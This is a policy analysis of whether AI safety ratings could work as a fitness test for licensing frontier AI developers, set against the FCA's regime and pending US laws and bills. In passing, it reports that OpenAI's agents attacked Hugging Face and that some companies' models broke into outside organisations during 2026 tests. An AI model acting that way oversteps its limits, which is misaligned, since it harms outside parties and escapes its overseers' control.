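The FCA's *Fit and Proper test for Employees and Senior Personnel* (2026) sets out a separate test for individuals. Before a firm asks for approval of a senior manager, it must satisfy itself that the person is fit for the job, according to the FCA (2024). The FCA looks at whether the person has managed a business that became insolvent, whether a regulator or court has criticised them, and whether an employer has dismissed them. Farrer & Co's *Fit and proper*, a law firm's guide, notes that a firm must check at least once a year for grounds to withdraw approval.

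The Act also protects applicants. If the FCA proposes to refuse permission, it must give its reasons in writing and allow at least 14 days for a reply. If it still refuses, it must give reasons again, and the applicant can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court. The tribunal can consider new evidence and send the decision back to the FCA. The FCA can demand documents, and anyone who knowingly misleads it in answering commits a crime.

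### No licence for frontier developers yet

No jurisdiction appears to make frontier developers pass a test of fitness for a licence. The United States has explicitly declined to create one. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to powerful models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes a clause under which nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the American drug regulator.

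The American government has restricted particular models. On 12 June it used export controls to stop Anthropic from offering two models, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that it lifted its restrictions on one of them, Fable 5, at the end of that month. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request. Both interventions concerned what the models could do and involved no ruling on whether the companies were fit to build them.

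The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models but doesn't require a licence. China comes somewhat closer to licensing, because companies must put many public AI services through a security assessment and register them before launch. But these requirements mainly check the service rather than the integrity and competence of the people who run the developer.

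### The ratings against the legal test

| Requirement | What the ratings offer | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum conditions, all of them met | Separate marks for criteria and domains | Minimums, because the totals are averages |
| Findings about named people | Information on posts, committees and some disputes | Any ruling on whether a particular manager is honest and competent |
| Verified evidence | Published documents, survey answers and press reports | Power to demand records or punish false answers |
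| Reasons | SaferAI and Stanford explain individual marks, and FLI summarises its reviewers' comments | Each FLI reviewer's grades and weights |
| A hearing | Stanford shows companies their draft scores, and FLI invites survey answers before grading | A duty to hear the company and answer its objections |
| An appeal | Nothing | An independent body that can overturn a grade |

The ratings are weakest at assessing individuals. SaferAI gives Anthropic 75% for having a Responsible Scaling Officer, but it scores the post and not the person who holds it, so the mark would stay the same if the company appointed someone with a record of hiding test results. The Future of Life Institute comes closer, because its reviewers consider how companies treat employees who complain. It also found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI offered reassuring public messages that didn't match their companies'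 commercial conduct. That is relevant to integrity, but it falls well short of a finding that a particular executive misled someone.

Verification is almost as serious a problem. Stelling and colleagues write that without independent auditing, outsiders can't distinguish a company with strong internal practices and thin documents from one with detailed promises and poor follow-through. A decision on fitness has to tell these two companies apart. They conclude that current frameworks may work better for helping companies improve themselves than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

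Ratings also go out of date because they describe a company on one date, which is a problem for conditions that apply continuously, as the FCA's do. FLI's latest grades, for example, predate the Hugging Face attack, which an authority deciding on OpenAI's fitness now would almost certainly have to consider.

Some of what FLI grades would be improper for a government to use. Its information-sharing domain includes a company's part in shaping AI safety laws and whether the company endorsed a ban on superintelligence. A campaigning nonprofit is free to judge companies on these points, but an authority that refused a licence partly because the applicant had lobbied against a bill would be punishing political speech. In the United States, it could expect a constitutional challenge. The authority also couldn't remove the two indicators and recalculate the grade, because reviewers give one letter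 for the whole domain.

### Where a pass mark would fall

If a licensing law set the pass mark at an overall C, or 2.0 points, in FLI's Summer 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would pass and the other six companies would fail. Google DeepMind would pass with 2.01 points, despite a C- in governance, the domain most relevant to a fitness decision.

That margin is too small to support a licensing decision. Google DeepMind could have failed and been refused a licence if one reviewer had graded it more harshly in a single domain, or if it had received a poor mark for not answering a survey from FLI, a nonprofit.

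If a licence required an overall grade of C, a company with no accountability could still get one because its disclosures and testing were good. Anthropic's total of 2.66 is the average of six domain scores that add up to 15.96, of which governance contributed between 3.0 and 3.3. If it had scored zero in governance, its total would still have been at least 12.66 ÷ 6 = 2.11, which is a C.

If a law required a score of 50% on SaferAI's ratings for a licence, no company would qualify until it rewrote its framework. Even a company that matched the best score on every criterion would get only 54%. Lawmakers would probably lower the pass mark rather than shut out the whole industry.

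A pass mark of 20% would admit five companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind scored exactly 20%, and its four dimension scores average 20.5%, so rounding aside, it clears the mark by half a point at most. SaferAI's middle marks are 25 points apart. Marking Google DeepMind one such step lower on a criterion worth 2% of the total would lower its total by half a point and could remove that margin.

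The pass mark would also fail some companies that scored higher for governance than companies it would pass, which is odd for a test of fitness. Microsoft and Amazon scored 25% and 21% for governance but would fail because their overall scores were 18%. Google DeepMind and Meta would pass despite governance scores of 12% and 15%.

Separate minimums for each area, as in the FCA's test, change the results considerably.

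| Rule | Companies that pass |
|---|---|
| FLI: C overall | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| FLI: at least C in every domain | None |
| FLI: at least C in every domain except existential safety | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| SaferAI: 50% overall | None |
| SaferAI: 20% overall | Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Google DeepMind |
| SaferAI: at least 20% in every dimension | Anthropic, OpenAI |

Minimum scores deal with the problem of averages, but someone still has to choose where to set them. Nobody has shown that a company just above 2.0 points or 20% is less likely to cause a disaster than one just below. Both companies that meet the stricter rules had models that broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026.

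### Four ways to use a rating

A binding pass mark would be cheap to administer, and applicants would know the standard in advance. An authority with few AI specialists could start work at once. A pass mark would also make favouritism harder, since a minister couldn't easily approve a well-connected company rated F.

The strongest objection to a binding pass mark is that it would let a private organisation decide who may do business. If FLI added indicators or changed its panel, as it did between its last two editions, the licensing standard would change without a vote or a public consultation. American courts have long been wary of such arrangements. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it accepted a private company's role in calculating telephone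 charges because the company only advised and the agency kept the final say. A licensing agency bound by FLI's rating would not have the final say.

Tying a licence to a rating would also give companies a strong reason to lobby the raters. A small nonprofit may have few of the rules about gifts and meetings that legislatures usually have. A company could offer it grants, privileged access to models or jobs for its staff, and argue for criteria that suited the company's own products. No public evidence suggests that an AI rater has yielded to such pressure, but no licence has yet depended on an AI rater's judgment.

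A pass mark would most hurt companies that publish little. Cohere, Naver and Magic have SaferAI's three lowest scores, and large developers can afford bigger policy teams. Non-American companies could also be at a disadvantage, because much of what they do may respond to national rules rather than a voluntary framework. The Future of Life Institute says the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect Chinese regulation. Defenders of a pass mark can fairly reply that licence applicants should have to write down their procedures, but applicants could give these to the authority in confidence. That would help the authority and leave the public rating unchanged.

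Under a looser rule, the authority would treat a rating as one piece of evidence among several. The raters have compared many companies, and an official who handles one application at a time may not have. If SaferAI notices that an applicant has dropped a promise from a new version of its framework, the official can ask why.

Officials who lack expertise might defer to the grade. They would look reckless if they approved a company with an F and something later went wrong, so refusing would seem safer. A minimum grade could then become a requirement in practice, without anyone having to defend it. The authority might also count the same evidence twice, once in a company's system card and again in a grade that relies on the card. It could reduce both risks by giving officials the rater's evidence and reasons first, and showing them the grade only after they have recorded their own view.

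An authority could also use the raters' questions without relying on their grades. SaferAI's 65 criteria come with checklists, and its published reasons show where each framework is vague. FLI's reviewers similarly noted that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executive approval. They found no defined decision-making authority at xAI. Based on these comments, an inspector could ask a developer to name the people who can stop a release, provide the minutes of the last time they considered it, and list every occasion when a senior executive overruled them.

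This approach uses the ratings where they are strongest and leaves the judgement to a public body. It doesn't penalise a company for keeping sensitive documents private, because the inspector can read them. But it needs skilled inspectors, whom a new authority would struggle to hire. Companies could also prepare polished answers to a published list. The lists have gaps too. An authority that asked only FLI's risk assessment questions would not have asked whether a company could contain its hacking tests.

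A low rating could instead trigger closer supervision, such as an extra inspection. Mistakes would then do less harm, because a company that didn't deserve its low grade would lose some staff time, whereas under a pass mark it would lose its business. Governance ratings in finance produced too many false alarms to be a good basis for punishment, but that many may be tolerable in a warning system.

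The incidents of 2026 provide the best argument against using low grades to trigger inspections. Low FLI grades would have sent inspectors to Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI that summer, while OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face. A supervisor with a limited budget who took a high grade as reassurance would have inspected the wrong companies. Events make better triggers than grades. A company might face an inspection, whatever its overall score, if it removed a commitment, released a model without a system card or declined to explain an incident. Raters already watch for most of these events.

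The best option is therefore for a licensing authority to borrow the raters' questions and use specific findings to trigger inspections. Using a grade as evidence is defensible only if raters change how they work.

### Making a rating usable as evidence

Access to internal records would make the biggest difference. British law already has a suitable arrangement, under which the FCA can require a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom it appoints or approves and whom the firm usually pays. A rater in that role could read test logs, minutes and security audits, and would report to the authority. Under the voluntary White House Accord, by contrast, outside auditors report to a committee of the company's board. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the agreement sets no detailed standards for what the auditors must test.

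Several politicians and executives have proposed broader access. Senator Maria Cantwell wants developers to give qualified auditors what they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. But a rater who signs a confidentiality agreement to get this access cannot publish all the evidence behind a mark, so outsiders can no longer check it.

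The rater would also have to publish reliability figures, as Stanford's researchers do. If FLI's totals typically varied by 0.1 from one panel to another, an authority would know that Google DeepMind's 2.01 meant only that the company was near the pass mark. Without such figures, the authority couldn't defend a decision based on a narrow margin before a tribunal.

Conflict rules should cover both money and advice. The Future of Life Institute found that payments from developers limited the independence of outside testing at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, a draft bill from Anthropic would address this by letting companies pay only evaluators on a government register, and only if the payment didn't depend on the result. That would remove the most direct incentive to be lenient, but a company that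 could choose its evaluator would still tend to choose a lenient one, so it would be safer for the authority to assign them. A rater also shouldn't assess an applicant whose framework it helped to write, as SaferAI helped to write G42's.

A right of reply would let the company see the draft and the evidence, correct errors and receive a written answer to its objections. FLI's confidential grading protects reviewers from pressure, but it makes a reply difficult because the company can't challenge reasons it hasn't seen. A tribunal also couldn't question anonymous reviewers. Publishing each reviewer's reasons without names would help the company reply, but the authority would still have to check the important findings itself and defend them as its own.

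### What current laws and bills provide

California's Senate Bill 53, which requires developers to publish frameworks, creates neither a licence nor an official role for ratings. A rating may also cover a different document from the one an official would need. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but they rated its Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. An official checking legal compliance would need to start with the Frontier Compliance Framework.

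The European Commission receives frameworks under the EU Code of Practice, and the AI Act lets it demand further documents and evaluate models itself, so it already has access that raters lack. A public rating could still help it compare companies. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions and suggest matching the two lists, which would make their scores easier to use in compliance work.

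FLI counts Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws already in force or due to take effect, alongside California's law and New York's RAISE Act. The bill is relevant here because of its audits, though their exact scope is unconfirmed. Scope matters because an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework will pass a company that follows a weak one.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI certifiers and auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors, with rules on conflicts of interest and a way to report misconduct. The current status of both bills is unconfirmed, so this section treats them as proposals rather than law. SB 813 shares a weakness with credit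 ratings, because companies would want the certificate for its legal benefits and certifiers could attract customers by being lenient. AB 1405 addresses part of that weakness and attaches no reward to a good result.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would also require independent audits and place heavier duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Scaling duties to size would burden small companies less than a single pass mark would.

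### The dispute over licensing

The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that the law normally lets companies take risks because insurance or damages can pay for the harm afterwards, but that nobody could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that AI companies themselves describe. It therefore calls for licences, independent testing and legal authority to stop an activity before it becomes too dangerous.

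Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, proposes banning superintelligence and pausing advanced development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process. Companies would then need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, which reported that the bill was still in committee. Developers would also have to open their data centres and digital systems to the agency, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). An agency with that access would have little need for a rating based on public documents.

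Some supporters of compulsory checks don't want outside organisations to carry them out. Representative Josh Gottheimer has introduced a bill under which the National Security Agency would review powerful models before release. He argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His point is strong for secret information about cyberattacks or weapons, but weaker for management and whistleblowing, which an outsider can assess without a clearance. His bill would let a developer release its model if the government missed its deadline, which reduces the risk of an understaffed agency holding up the industry.

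The White House rejects compulsory licensing because it thinks heavy regulation would stifle American innovation. Opponents can also argue that licences protect established companies, which have the lawyers and policy staff to get them. The rating tables give this argument some support, since a pass mark would mostly admit large developers. Anthropic's draft bill reflects a narrower fear that officials would make arbitrary decisions. It would protect companies by allowing only a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and only for an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries or over $1 billion in damage. But evidence that a company is badly run would rarely prove an imminent threat, so an unfit developer could continue until it was close to causing a disaster.

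Much of the disagreement is about whether an authority could recognise an unfit developer before serious harm occurred, and the ratings don't yet settle that question. If an authority could do so, waiting for proof of an imminent threat would be hard to justify. Otherwise, a licensing system might exclude newcomers and reassure the public without making anyone safer.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any federal AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues say the states may act sooner (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).
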